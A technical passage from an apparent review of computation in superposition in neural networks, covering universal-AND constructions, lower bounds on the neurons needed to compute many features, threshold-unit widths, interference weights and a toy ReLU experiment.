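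A ReLU also stops errors from averaging out. Suppose neurons compute the AND of two features from their readings, as ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1), and only feature 1 is present. With exact readings, the input to the ReLU is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0. If interference shifts this input by +0.2 in half of the neurons and by −0.2 in the other half, the average shift is zero, but the outputs are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. The ReLU removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so averaging over more neurons leaves the error at 0.1.

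Sharing neurons causes another problem, even when every input has its own coordinate. Suppose one neuron computes

ReLU(wheel + window + fur + ears − 1).

The neuron outputs 1 for a wheel and a window, which should indicate a car, and for fur and ears, which should indicate a dog. It also outputs 1 for a wheel and ears, which should indicate nothing in particular. The output is the same for all six pairs of the four inputs. If a later layer uses this neuron as evidence for "car", fur and ears will also count as evidence for a car. The neuron also has only one bias. Responding to any one active input requires a bias of 0, to any two −1, and to any three −2. In storage, each readout can have its own bias.

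Finally, the results must be accurate enough for the next layer to use. With 1,000 inputs and two of them active, one AND is true and 499,499 are false. If one reading in 10,000 were wrong, about 50 false ANDs would read as true. Small errors can also add up. A later neuron that sums ten false readings of 0.1 receives 1, the same as it would from one true AND. Because k active inputs make k(k − 1)/2 ANDs true, ten active inputs produce 45 active outputs. The uniform error margins discussed earlier therefore matter more here than for storage.

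### Universal AND with shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues showed that a layer can overcome these problems if its inputs are sparse enough. Their solution to universal AND does not need a separate neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair of inputs.

Instead, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 0 when at most one of its inputs is active, 1 when two are active and 2 when three are. A nonzero output from one neuron shows only that some pair in its subset is active. But each pair belongs to the subsets of many neurons, and the other members of those subsets differ between neurons. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both of its members. They all respond when both members are active, but when some other pair is active, only the few that also receive that pair respond.

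Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.1. The inputs form 499,500 pairs, so the layer has about one neuron for every 50 ANDs. Each neuron receives about 100 inputs. Any two inputs share about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 neurons, any three share about 10, and any four share about one. The table shows the readout for one pair, where "outside" means an input not in the pair.

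| Active inputs | Outputs of the roughly 100 shared neurons | Expected reading | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | All 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One member and one outside input | About 10 output 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two outside inputs | About one outputs 1, the rest 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Both members | All 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both members and one outside input | About 90 output 1, about 10 output 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

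The network can distinguish a true AND from a false one because both inputs in the pair connect to every neuron they share, whereas any other input connects to each of those neurons with probability 0.1.

These are averages, and in any particular random draw the number of shared neurons would range from about 60 to about 150 across the 499,500 pairs. When exactly two inputs are active, a true AND always reads exactly 1, but a false reading depends on how many of the pair's shared neurons the outside input connects to. The worst of the roughly 500 million combinations of a pair and an outside input would give a false reading of about one third, so a threshold at 0.5 would still get every AND right.

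At this size, the shared layer saves neurons but not connections. It has about a million connections (10,000 neurons with 100 each), and the layer with dedicated neurons has 999,000 (499,500 neurons with two each).

### What limits the construction

The connection probability has to be high enough that pairs of inputs share neurons, but low enough that other inputs cause only small false readings. At 0.01, two inputs would share one neuron on average, and more than a third of pairs would share none, making their ANDs unreadable. At 0.3, two inputs would share 900 neurons, but one outside input would cause a false reading of 0.3. Reducing the typical false reading from 0.1 to 0.01 while keeping 100 shared neurons per pair would require a probability of 0.01 and a million neurons, about twice as many as the solution with dedicated neurons requires.

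Readings of false ANDs also grow with the number of active inputs. If one member of a pair is active along with k − 1 inputs outside the pair, the expected reading is 0.1(k − 1). With up to six active inputs, readings therefore reach 0.5 for false ANDs and range from 1 to 1.4 for true ones. Even after the best shift and rescaling, the largest error is ¼. A weighted sum of the inputs achieves the same error without a hidden layer, so the construction is useful here only if fewer than six inputs are active.

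A better readout can remove much of this error. It takes the average over the neurons that receive both members, subtracts the average over those that receive only the first and the average over those that receive only the second, and adds the average over those that receive neither. If at most one member is active, the four averages cancel in expectation, whichever outside inputs are active. For example, if the first member and one outside input are active, the first two averages are both 0.1 and the others are 0, which leaves only random variation, typically about 0.03. If both members and one outside input are active, the reading is 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.9. Each further outside input lowers this reading by another 10 percent, so sparsity still matters.

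The great advantage of the construction is how slowly its width grows with the number of inputs. Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to (log m)²/√d, where d is the number of neurons. Two inputs then share about (log m)⁴ neurons however wide the layer is, while the fraction of these that an outside input reaches shrinks as d grows. For a fixed number of active inputs, they conclude that a width of order

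(log m)⁸ / ε²

keeps every reading within ε of its correct value. Such a width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of log m. The number of pairs grows like m², so for large enough m the saving is enormous.

This guarantee covers every input with at most k active features, although the connections are random. There are about mᵏ such inputs, and the probability that a random layer fails on any particular one falls faster than every power of 1/m. For large m, the probability that a random layer fails on at least one of them is therefore below 1, so some choice of connections works for all of them.

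However, the formula is a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million inputs, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion. With an error of 0.1, dividing by ε² raises this to 2.5 trillion, five times the number of pairs. But the eighth power comes more from slack in the proof than from a real need for that many neurons. In the worked example, doubling the number of neurons to 20,000 while keeping the connection probability at 0.1 would be enough to handle a million inputs, which form about 500 billion pairs. With two active inputs, the worst false reading would still be about one third. A fixed, fairly coarse tolerance therefore requires a width that grows only like log m, whereas high precision requires a much wider layer.

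The same approach works for larger combinations. With a bias of −2, a neuron responds only when at least three of its inputs are active, and the readout for a triple averages the neurons that receive all three members. The 1,000 inputs form about 166 million triples. For each triple to share 100 of the 10,000 neurons, the connection probability must rise to about 0.22. This also raises the typical false reading to about 0.22 when two members and one outside input are active.

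With ANDs of several sizes, a linear readout can produce any Boolean function of a few inputs. For instance, "a or b, and also c" equals

(a AND c) + (b AND c) − (a AND b AND c).

Hänni and colleagues use this to compute small logical circuits in a single layer. But the width they need grows exponentially with the circuit's depth, because a circuit with L levels of two-input gates can depend on 2ᴸ inputs.

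Hänni and colleagues designed these connections by hand. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network to compute ReLUs and report that it learned a similar code, in which each input uses a small set of neurons and the sets overlap. They call the match only suggestive, because their inputs are graded and each function depends on a single input.

### When the inputs overlap too

So far, the inputs have been basis-aligned, meaning that each has its own coordinate, so an inactive input contributes exactly 0 to every neuron. If the inputs are in superposition, a neuron has to read each input in its subset from the previous layer's activations and add up the readings. It can do both with a single weight vector, the sum of the feature directions in its subset. But every reading now includes interference, even when the input being read is inactive.

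Suppose the previous layer stores the 1,000 inputs along random directions in 500 dimensions, and only one input is active. The reading of each inactive input is typically off by 1/√500, or about 0.045. A neuron adds about 100 of these readings, and if their errors have random signs, the total is typically off by √100 × 0.045, or about 0.45. A neuron connected to the active input should have a total of 1 − 1 = 0 before its ReLU. With these errors, about half of such neurons have a positive total, and the average output across all of them is about 0.18 instead of 0.

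The layer therefore gives a false reading of about 0.18 for every pair that includes the active input, although no other input is active. With basis-aligned inputs, the reading was 0. Averaging over more neurons doesn't help, because each ReLU has already discarded the negative errors. A more negative bias would keep more of these neurons at zero, but it would also lower the readings for true ANDs.

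Adding inputs is much harder when they are in superposition. A basis-aligned input adds nothing to any neuron while it is inactive, so the main difficulty of adding one is that the network must compute the correct output for more pairs of inputs. A superposed input adds a little noise to every neuron that reads it, even when the input is inactive.

A rough calculation shows how much wider the layer must be. Let the previous layer and the computing layer both have width d, keep the number of active inputs fixed, and ignore logarithmic factors. For every pair to share some neurons, the connection probability must be about 1/√d, so each neuron adds about m/√d readings. The typical error of each is 1/√d. The typical squared error of the total is then

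(m/√d) × (1/d) = m / d^(3/2).

The total error has to stay well below 1, the difference between one active input and two, so d must be at least of order m^(2/3). For a million inputs, that is 10,000 dimensions before logarithmic factors. The required width now grows as a power of m instead of polylogarithmically.

### Which power of m

Hänni and colleagues give several widths that are easy to confuse. In the table, m is the number of inputs, except in the last row, where it is the number of features in each layer of a circuit. The last four rows omit logarithmic factors.

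| Where the figure appears | Task | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Universal AND, basis-aligned inputs | Polylogarithmic in m, divided by ε² |
| Abstract | Universal AND, superposed inputs | m^(2/3) |
| Theorem 2 and Corollary 13 | Universal AND, superposed inputs | √m / ε² |
| Corollary 4 | Universal AND, superposed inputs, exactly k active | Any fixed power of m |
| Theorem 8 | Circuit with many layers | m^(2/3) k² |

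The abstract and Theorem 2 give different widths for the same task. The calculation above agrees with the abstract and doesn't support a width of √m for a layer that reads each input separately, as the layer in the proof of Theorem 2 does. With a million inputs and a width of 1,000, each neuron would add about 32,000 readings, and the total would typically be off by 5.6. The proof of Theorem 2 is only a sketch. It includes the claim that careful tracking of the errors leads to √m, but not the steps.

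Corollary 13 in the appendix gives another derivation, but it also has a gap. It starts from a theorem about layers that compute a chosen list of ANDs. When readings have errors of about 1/√d, the argument behind that theorem allows about d^(3/2) ANDs. Universal AND requires about m²/2, so the width would have to be about m^(4/3). That is more than the number of inputs, so the inputs would not need to be in superposition.

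A different construction, in Corollary 4, nevertheless achieves a width of √m, at least when exactly k inputs are active. The corollary shows that a layer with random weights can compute universal AND on superposed inputs with an error of about 1/√d, as long as m is no larger than some fixed power of d. If the number of active inputs can vary, Hänni and colleagues add two layers that first bring all activation vectors to about the same length. Because the readout uses whatever overlap each neuron happens to have with the two relevant features, the random layer doesn't have to read the inputs one by one, and the errors of thousands of separate readings don't accumulate. Universal AND therefore requires the m^(2/3) width only if the network reads every input separately.

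Theorem 8 assumes a circuit that computes about m chosen functions per layer, rather than the AND of every pair. A deep network can't compute every pair at every layer, because 1,000 features would become 499,500 after one layer and about 125 billion after two. The network assigns a random set of neurons to each chosen AND, so Adler and Shavit express the width in terms of the number of output features, m′, as order m′^(2/3). The abstract's figure of m^(2/3) uses the number of input features, m. In universal AND, m′ is about m²/2, so that width is only about m′^(1/3).

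The correction layers described earlier keep errors from building up with depth. *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports that errors in Bushnaq and Mendel's original scheme, which it revises, grew too large over several layers.

### Spurious connections between features

Shared dimensions also make a network's weights harder to interpret. To see how one feature affects another, researchers can multiply the weight matrices along the path between them, which gives a single number called a virtual weight. In a network that only has to copy three features, stored along the three directions at 120 degrees from the start of the report, the virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1, but the weight from each feature to every other is −0.5. A researcher could mistake these negative weights for inhibition between the features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*,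 call such connections interference weights. In a preliminary experiment, they trained two copies of a small network from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that, in a similar toy network, removing the weights its method ranked least important reduced the loss below that of the full network.

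Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the token "IN" is followed by "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path from input to output favors "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make predictions worse. Expanding the model's 2.9 million parameters gave about 331 million virtual weights, and removing the 70 percent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so size alone could not distinguish them. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample helped at least slightly on average, so even a perfect filter for interference would leave a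 very large number of connections to interpret.

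## How large the gap between storing and computing is

Hänni and colleagues' constructions show that certain widths are enough for universal AND, but they don't rule out narrower layers. Adler and Shavit proved the first general lower bounds. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, a layer can store m′ features in about log m′ dimensions, because that many dimensions can hold m′ nearly orthogonal directions. To compute m′ features, a network needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, so d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features.

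Ignoring constants, a layer needs about 20 dimensions to store a million features, and a network needs about 4,500 neurons to compute them. Doubling the width squares the number of features a layer can store but multiplies the number a network can compute by slightly less than four. Adler and Shavit call this an exponential gap. Its meaning depends on how they prove it and what they count.

### The lower bound, premise by premise

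The proof compares the number of tasks a network must be able to perform with the number of settings its parameters can take. It does not use ReLUs or interference.

Adler and Shavit's argument starts from a fixed architecture that must be able to perform every task in a large family. Only the parameters may change between tasks. They treat everything else as a black box, so the argument covers any activation function and any wiring.

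Different tasks then need different parameters. Suppose there are three inputs, and each task is to output the ANDs of their three pairs in a different order. The first output might be "1 AND 2" in one task and "2 AND 3" in another. When only inputs 1 and 2 are active, that output must be 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, so the same parameters can't serve both. There are six orders, so the network needs at least six parameter settings. Two bits allow only four, so it needs at least three bits.

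For m′ ANDs there are m′! orders, and distinguishing them takes log₂(m′!) bits, which is about m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44). For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits. A few tasks may have shorter descriptions, but fewer than one in a thousand can have a description that is shorter by 11 bits or more.

The last step converts the number of bits into a number of neurons. Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of layers, each with d inputs and d outputs, and a fixed number of bits per weight. Each layer then has d² weights, so the number of bits the network can hold is proportional to d². It must hold about m′ log m′ bits, so d must be at least about √(m′ log m′). With two layers of 8-bit weights, the network can hold 16d² bits. This must be at least 18.5 million, so d must be at least about 1,100.

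This calculation keeps the constants, so it allows a fairer comparison with storage. The table lists it alongside the width at which random directions are guaranteed to store the same number of features with errors of at most ½ when at most two features are active.

| Number of features | Dimensions that are enough for storing | Minimum neurons for computing, two layers of 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
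| 1 million | 880 | 1,100 |
| 1 billion | 1,300 | 42,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1,800 | 1.5 million |

The proven gap between storing and computing is small at a million features. It becomes very large as the number of features grows, because each thousandfold increase adds only the same few hundred dimensions to the storage figure.

The assumptions about depth and precision affect only the number of neurons. With 100 layers instead of two, the minimum width for a million ANDs falls from about 1,100 to about 150, but the network still needs the same number of bits. If weights had unlimited precision, a single weight could hold all 18.5 million bits. Parameters are therefore the more basic resource, as they are for the small networks packed together in *Circuits in Superposition*.

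### Allowing for mistakes

Real networks make errors, which could undermine the argument, because two tasks that differ only on the inputs where a network fails can share the same parameters. Adler and Shavit avoid this by using a smaller family of tasks. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, with ε below ½, they keep only tasks that differ from one another on more than 2ε of the inputs. The task can then still be identified by running the imperfect network on every input and finding the closest match, much as a decoder uses an error-correcting code to recover a garbled message.

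At least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders remain in this family. For a million ANDs, allowing an error rate of 10 percent lowers the requirement by only about a fifth, from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million.

Adler and Shavit measure errors only on inputs that make exactly one of the requested ANDs true, because a network that always returned 0 could otherwise score well. For example, if a task asked for the ANDs of 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 inputs, and every pair of active inputs were equally likely, that network would be right 98 percent of the time. *A Lay Introduction to "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition"*, a forum post by one of the researchers behind the earlier AND construction, describes the basic counting argument as "arguably 'obvious'" but says that making it rigorous in the presence of noise was hard.

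### A nearly matching construction

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound. It computes any list of m′ pairwise ANDs with about √m′ log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. Ignoring constants, a million ANDs need about 20,000 neurons, or 4.5 times the lower bound. As their definition requires, the inputs and outputs are both in superposition and every output is exactly 0 or 1.

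The main idea is to give each AND an output channel, a small random set of neurons that receive both of the AND's inputs. With a bias of −1, these neurons respond when both inputs are active. The network then averages over the channel, writes the result into a new superposed code and removes the remaining noise with a threshold.

Output channels work only for inputs that appear in few ANDs. Suppose each channel has about log m′ neurons and two inputs each appear in t ANDs. Each input then reaches about t log m′ of the √m′ log m′ neurons, so by chance they share about

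(t²/√m′) log m′

neurons. If t is well above m′^(1/4), these accidental overlaps outnumber the neurons in a real channel. For a million ANDs, the limit is about 32 ANDs per input. Inputs that appear in more get a random code of their own, as in universal AND, and pairs that combine the two kinds of input need a mixture of both methods.

The guarantee covers inputs with at most two active features. For k active features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network, so that every active pair appears in some copy without the others. This multiplies the number of neurons by about k2ᵏ log m. For three active features out of a million, the factor is about 480, again ignoring constants. The extended version saves nothing at this size, because giving each of a million ANDs its own neuron would multiply the original construction's neuron count by only 50. The bounds nearly match for two active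 features but are far apart for more than two.

### One fixed task can be much cheaper

The lower bound applies to an architecture that can perform a whole family of tasks. Adler and Shavit state that the bound sets no minimum for any particular function.

Universal AND is a single function that takes m inputs and has about m²/2 outputs, so a million outputs come from about 1,415 inputs. Hänni and colleagues can compute it on superposed inputs with a width of about √m, at least when exactly k inputs are active. This is roughly the fourth root of the number of outputs, or about 38 for a million, before constants and logarithmic factors. Their more cautious figure of m^(2/3) gives about 126. Both widths are far below 4,500, but neither contradicts the bound, because the bound depends on the bits needed to specify which function in a family is wanted, and a family with one member needs none.

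The number of bits depends on which choices the family of tasks leaves open. Adler and Shavit also consider tasks that specify which ANDs to compute but not their order. The table applies their counting method to computing a million ANDs without errors.

| Task | What the parameters must specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of 1,415 inputs, in any order | Nothing | 0 |
| A million of the 2 million pairs of 2,000 inputs, in any order | Which pairs | 2.0 million |
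| A million of the pairs of a million inputs, in any order | Which pairs | 20.4 million |
| A fixed set of a million pairs, in a required order | The order | 18.5 million |

All four tasks involve a million ANDs, yet the first needs no bits and the third needs more than 20 million. The bound therefore measures how much the connections between inputs and outputs can vary within the task. When the outputs can come in any order and the network may make errors, Adler and Shavit prove only a weaker bound, proportional to m′. They acknowledge that their sharpest results rely on ordered outputs.

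The readout must also be fixed in advance for the order to matter. If it could change with the task, it could relabel the outputs while the network stayed the same. Hänni and colleagues allow such changes, since they choose a separate readout for each AND after they know the network's weights. For a million ANDs read from 1,000 neurons, the readouts contain a billion numbers that aren't counted in the network's size.

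A trained language model has only one set of weights, but its architecture could have learned many other functions, so whether it resembles a fixed function or a family of functions depends on the question. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the bound to language models by imagining the same architecture trained on different shuffles of a text of r words. If sufficiently different shuffles always produced sufficiently different functions, the parameters would need about r log r bits, but Adler and Shavit do not try to prove this.

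They also conclude that the bound limits pruning, distillation and the use of fewer bits per weight. This follows if the compressed network must still be able to perform every task in the family. If it only has to reproduce one trained function, the bound doesn't rule out a much smaller network. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that applying the limit to pruning or distillation requires evidence that the model's task and parameters meet the theorem's assumptions.

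### Arbitrary connections, not nonlinear functions

The same lower bound holds for permutations, although they compute no new nonlinear function, because the proof counts permutations in both cases. For ANDs, it keeps the set of ANDs fixed and varies only the order of the outputs.

So the theorem doesn't show that computing needs so much width because the functions are nonlinear. At least part of the gap comes from having to specify arbitrary connections in a limited space. Storage has a similar requirement, but the usual figure leaves it out. To store a million features in about 20 dimensions, the encoder needs a direction with 20 coordinates for each feature, or 20 million numbers. A square weight matrix with 20 million entries has about 4,500 rows and 4,500 columns. The two widths in the original comparison, 20 and 4,500, therefore correspond to matrices with the same number of entries.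 Storage looks so much more compact because its encoder can be a long, thin matrix with one column per feature, and only the short side counts as width. A layer deep inside a network, with d inputs and d outputs, has to use a square matrix.

### Why the published widths seem to conflict

Adler and Shavit attribute the small number of neurons in the earlier AND construction to its clean inputs and outputs, which add weights without adding neurons. But they also write that their bound holds in "all four combinations" of superposed and separate inputs and outputs. The two statements are compatible if the second refers to the bound on bits, which holds however the network represents its inputs and outputs. The bound on neurons also requires square matrices.

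However, this explanation doesn't cover the version of universal AND with superposed inputs, where the weight matrix is square and the width is still below the supposed minimum. Shi and colleagues instead attribute the mismatch to a difference between the tasks. Hänni and colleagues compute one fixed collection of ANDs, whereas Adler and Shavit require an architecture that can compute any ordered list. Shi and colleagues also reject the idea that the mismatch comes from approximate versus exact answers, because a threshold can make approximate readings exact.

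Their explanation is better because it accounts for both versions of universal AND. It also fits the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues, which compute chosen lists of functions, a task much closer to Adler and Shavit's. These circuits have a width of about m′^(2/3), well above √m′, so the apparent violation disappears.

### Counting only the stored vector

Li and colleagues give each pair of features its own threshold unit but count only the width of the stored vector. They store m features along random directions in d dimensions and activate a random set of k features. Each unit adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a bias.

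A rough calculation explains these results. Without interference, the sum of two features' readings is 2 when both are active, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. Interference gives each reading a typical error of σ = √(k/d). The largest error is about λ₁σ among the k active features, where λ₁ = √(2 ln k), and about λ₀σ among the m − k inactive ones, where λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)).

The false AND most likely to pass the threshold pairs the highest-reading active feature with the highest-reading inactive one, giving a sum of about 1 + (λ₁ + λ₀)σ. The true AND most likely to fail pairs the two active features with the lowest readings, giving about 2 − 2λ₁σ. One bias can separate them only if

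1 + (λ₁ + λ₀)σ < 2 − 2λ₁σ,

which means that d must exceed k(3λ₁ + λ₀)². If the bias is instead fixed at the midpoint, 3/2, the error on the false AND must stay below ½, so d must exceed 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)².

When log m is much larger than log k, λ₀ dominates, and these two widths become 2k log m and 8k log m, with natural logarithms. At these widths, every output is right with high probability. Li and colleagues find that both widths double if the expected number of wrong outputs must also approach zero. The last column of the table applies their fuller formulas to 20 active features out of a million.

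| Requirement | Bias | Width when log m is much larger than log k | Estimate for k = 20, m = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output right | Best | 2k log m | 3,200 |
| Expected number of errors near zero | Best | 4k log m | 3,400 |
| Every output right | Midpoint | 8k log m | 4,700 |
| Expected number of errors near zero | Midpoint | 16k log m | 5,400 |

The eightfold range appears only when m is vastly larger than k. In the example, the largest of the four widths is 1.7 times the smallest. If log m and log k are nearly equal, all four widths approach 32k log k.

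The bias matters because many more pairs can produce one kind of error than the other. In the example, about 20 million pairs have one active member, but only 190 have two. Raising the bias toward 2 makes errors more likely on the 190 true ANDs but less likely on the millions of false ones, whose margin rises from ½ toward 1. Since errors shrink like 1/√d, doubling the margin would allow a quarter of the width.

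### Why an average can look worse than a typical case

The two requirements differ because many units share the same readings, so one bad reading can cause many errors at once. Here, an unusually high reading of one active feature raises its sums with all m − k inactive features.

The same sharing explains the factor of two. The expected number of errors is the sum of the individual error probabilities, so sharing readings does not change it. The k(m − k) pairs with one active member combine only m different readings, so their largest error is about √(2 ln m)σ when log m is much larger than log k. If their errors were all independent, the largest would be about 2√(ln m)σ, which is √2 times as large and so requires twice the width.

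Li and colleagues simulated 1,024 active features with the midpoint bias to show the difference. In the most extreme case, the total number of features, m, was 1,024 to the power of 64, a number with 193 digits. At 1.5 times the width at which success becomes likely, every output was right in all 4,096 trials, but the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. No realistic experiment would reveal those errors. With about a trillion features, the two requirements nearly agreed at the same relative width. No errors occurred in 4,095 of the 4,096 trials, and the expected number was 0.0009.

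Other standards can differ far more. The average fraction of wrong outputs approaches zero as long as d grows faster than k, whatever the value of m. With 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, one network had at least one wrong output in 85 percent of trials, although the expected fraction of wrong outputs was below 10⁻²¹. The fraction was this small because nearly all of the network's ANDs involved two inactive features and were easy to get right. By contrast, the midpoint rule needs a width of order k² log m to be right for every possible set of k active features.

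### Computing an AND compared with recovering its inputs

The same model provides a direct comparison with storage. To recover individual features, the threshold only has to separate the highest-reading inactive feature, at about λ₀σ, from the lowest-reading active one, at about 1 − λ₁σ. This requires

d > k(λ₁ + λ₀)²,

compared with k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² for pairwise ANDs. For recovery, both standards of success require the same width.

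Computing the ANDs directly therefore takes up to four times the width needed to recover the features. The ratio is close to 4 when log m and log k are nearly equal and falls toward 1 as m becomes much larger than k. When m = k⁴, the widths are 50k log k for ANDs and 18k log k for recovery, a ratio of 2.8. Li and colleagues conclude that, in the limit of very large m, computing an AND directly requires no more capacity than recovering its inputs.

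Even the factor of four comes from doing everything in one step. A decoder could first recover every feature with a threshold and then compute the ANDs from exact zeros and ones, which would need no more stored width than recovery. This takes an extra layer with a unit for every feature, but this way of counting doesn't include those units.

The widths also depend on using a random linear code. If the stored vector can be any function of the active features, 2k dimensions are enough for all pairwise ANDs. Li and colleagues number the features and store the coefficients of a polynomial that is 0 at each active feature's number and at least 1 at every other feature's number. A unit can then detect an AND by checking whether the polynomial's values at the two features' numbers add up to less than ½. For 20 active features out of a million, this takes only 40 coefficients, but some have more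 than 200 digits, so a few dimensions can hold many bits.

### What "harder" means

The table puts the different counts together, without constants except in the first row.

| What is counted | Task | Storing or recovering | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the stored vector, with free threshold units | All pairwise ANDs of m features, m much larger than k | 2k log m | 2k log m to 16k log m |
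| Neurons, with free readouts | All pairwise ANDs, m′ in total | log m′ | m′^(1/4) |
| Bits in the weights | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | m′ log m′, in the encoder | m′ log m′ |
| Neurons in square layers | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | log m′ | √(m′ log m′) |

The first row best measures what the AND itself adds, because it compares computing and recovery using the same stored vector and the same kind of unit. By that measure, computing is sometimes no harder than recovery, and otherwise harder by a modest constant factor. The second row shows a real increase for a fixed task once a limited number of neurons must do the nonlinear computation. However, m′^(1/4) is the width of a known construction, and nobody has shown that a narrower layer would fail.

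Only the last row has an exponential gap with a matching lower bound. That row covers networks that pass superposed features through square layers and must be able to connect them in any way a task requires. This plausibly describes the middle of a large model before training, when the architecture must allow for any connections the model may need to learn from the data. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, d²/log₂ d is about 7.5 million, so by this rough measure the layer could compute millions of freely chosen features, but not the exponentially many it could store. A trained layer might compute more if its features follow a regular pattern, as the outputs of universal AND do.

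## Deciding whether a trained network computes in superposition

The universal-AND constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To test whether it does, researchers have trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons and examined what the networks learned. The first apparent success depended on a quirk of the network's design.

### One hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

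In Braun and colleagues' task, 50 neurons have to compute the ReLUs of 100 sparse inputs. A fixed matrix E embeds the inputs in 1,000 dimensions, each along a random unit vector. The neurons take the embedded vector as input, and a residual connection adds that vector to their output. The transpose Eᵀ maps the sum to 100 outputs. The target output for each input x is x + ReLU(x). The residual connection supplies the x, so the neurons seem to have only the 100 ReLUs left to compute.

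The trained network had a loss per feature below 0.0833, the baseline for computing 50 ReLUs exactly and ignoring the other 50. It therefore seemed to compute in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues found a different explanation by writing out the network's output:

output = EᵀEx + C ReLU(Ax).

Here A and C combine the neurons' input and output weights with E. If the directions in E were orthogonal, EᵀE would be the identity matrix I, and the residual connection would supply exactly x. Because they overlap slightly, the neurons can reach the target only if

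C ReLU(Ax) = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE.

The diagonal of M is zero, and its other entries typically have a magnitude of about 0.03. If only input 2 is active, with value 1, the neurons have to produce 1 at output 2 and a small positive or negative number at each of the other 99 outputs. The network's real task was therefore to compute 100 ReLUs plus a particular linear mixture of the inputs.

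Bhagat and colleagues then trained a simpler network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them choose M. With the M that E produces, they reproduced the original results. A network trained with a random M also beat the baseline on sparse inputs, but with M = 0 the advantage disappeared. When they varied the typical size of the entries in a random M from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell until the size reached about 0.03 and then rose again. They also tested whether mixing only helps training find a good solution that would work without it, by continuing to train a successful network on the clean target. Its loss immediately returned to the baseline, so the solution depends on the mixing.

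### Why the clean target gave no advantage

A short calculation shows that no network of this kind can beat the baseline on a clean target if only one input is active at a time. The neurons have no biases, so doubling a single active input doubles every output. Let B be the 100 × 100 matrix whose columns are the network's outputs when each input in turn is 1. A perfect network would have B = I. But all the information passes through 50 neurons, so B has rank at most 50. If its diagonal entries add up to T, the squares of all its entries add up to at least T²/50, by the same argument that limits linear readouts. The total squared error is therefore at least

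100 − 2T + T²/50.

This is smallest at T = 50, where it equals 50. Computing 50 ReLUs exactly and ignoring the rest also gives an error of 50, which becomes 0.0833 per feature after averaging over the possible input values. The baseline is therefore optimal for very sparse inputs. A network that fails to beat it might still be sharing its neurons, because sharing doesn't reduce squared error here.

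Mixing changes this because the neurons now have to approximate I + M when an input is positive. The identity matrix stretches all directions equally, so covering any 50 of them leaves half of the error. I + M stretches some directions more than others, and the neurons can cover the 50 that it stretches most. A rough calculation for random directions in 1,000 dimensions gives a remaining error of about 28 instead of 50. Ignoring the mixing terms for negative inputs adds about 10, for a total of 38, or 0.064 per feature. The benefit grows in proportion to the size of M's entries and the added error grows with the square of that size, so the loss should be lowest at some intermediate size. For a symmetric random M, that size is about 0.03, close to the minimum in the sweep.

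This agrees with Bhagat and colleagues' finding from the weights that the neurons read and write almost entirely within the 50 most stretched directions. But their account is incomplete. They built a network by factoring M into two matrices, one of them without negative entries. Its loss was lower than the baseline's and followed a curve similar to the trained network's as the mixing grew, but it was higher than the trained network's, and its weights were less sparse. They also did not work out the best network without sharing for the mixed target. The simplest candidate, 50 exact ReLUs that ignore the mixing terms, would have a loss of about 0.116 on that target, so the trained network's advantage was larger than the comparison with 0.0833 suggests.

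The network with mixing also looks superposed, because it responds to all 100 features in nearly the same way and several neurons together supply about 70 percent of each correct response. Bhagat and colleagues' result shows that the low loss is not evidence of an advantage in computing ReLUs, but it does not rule out that features share these neurons, so the "probably" in their title is appropriate.

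With denser inputs, a network can also beat the baseline without sharing neurons between features. When each input was active at least about 20 percent of the time, the trained networks used one neuron for each of about half the features and added a constant offset to the remaining outputs. Bhagat and colleagues matched this performance with a hand-built network. A fair baseline therefore has to be the best network without shared neurons, including networks that use tricks such as constant offsets.

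### The same task with a different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x), and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. The fourth power penalizes one large error far more than many small ones, so ignoring half of the features leads to a high loss. Ten errors of 0.1 add up to 0.1 when squared but only 0.001 when raised to the fourth power, while an error of 1 contributes 1 in both cases.

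The standard deviation of the 100 features' errors, divided by their mean, measures how unevenly a network treats its features. This ratio is 1 if half of the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. Training on squared error gave a ratio of 0.999. Training with each higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8, gave a ratio between 0.028 and 0.046, so all 100 features had nearly the same error.

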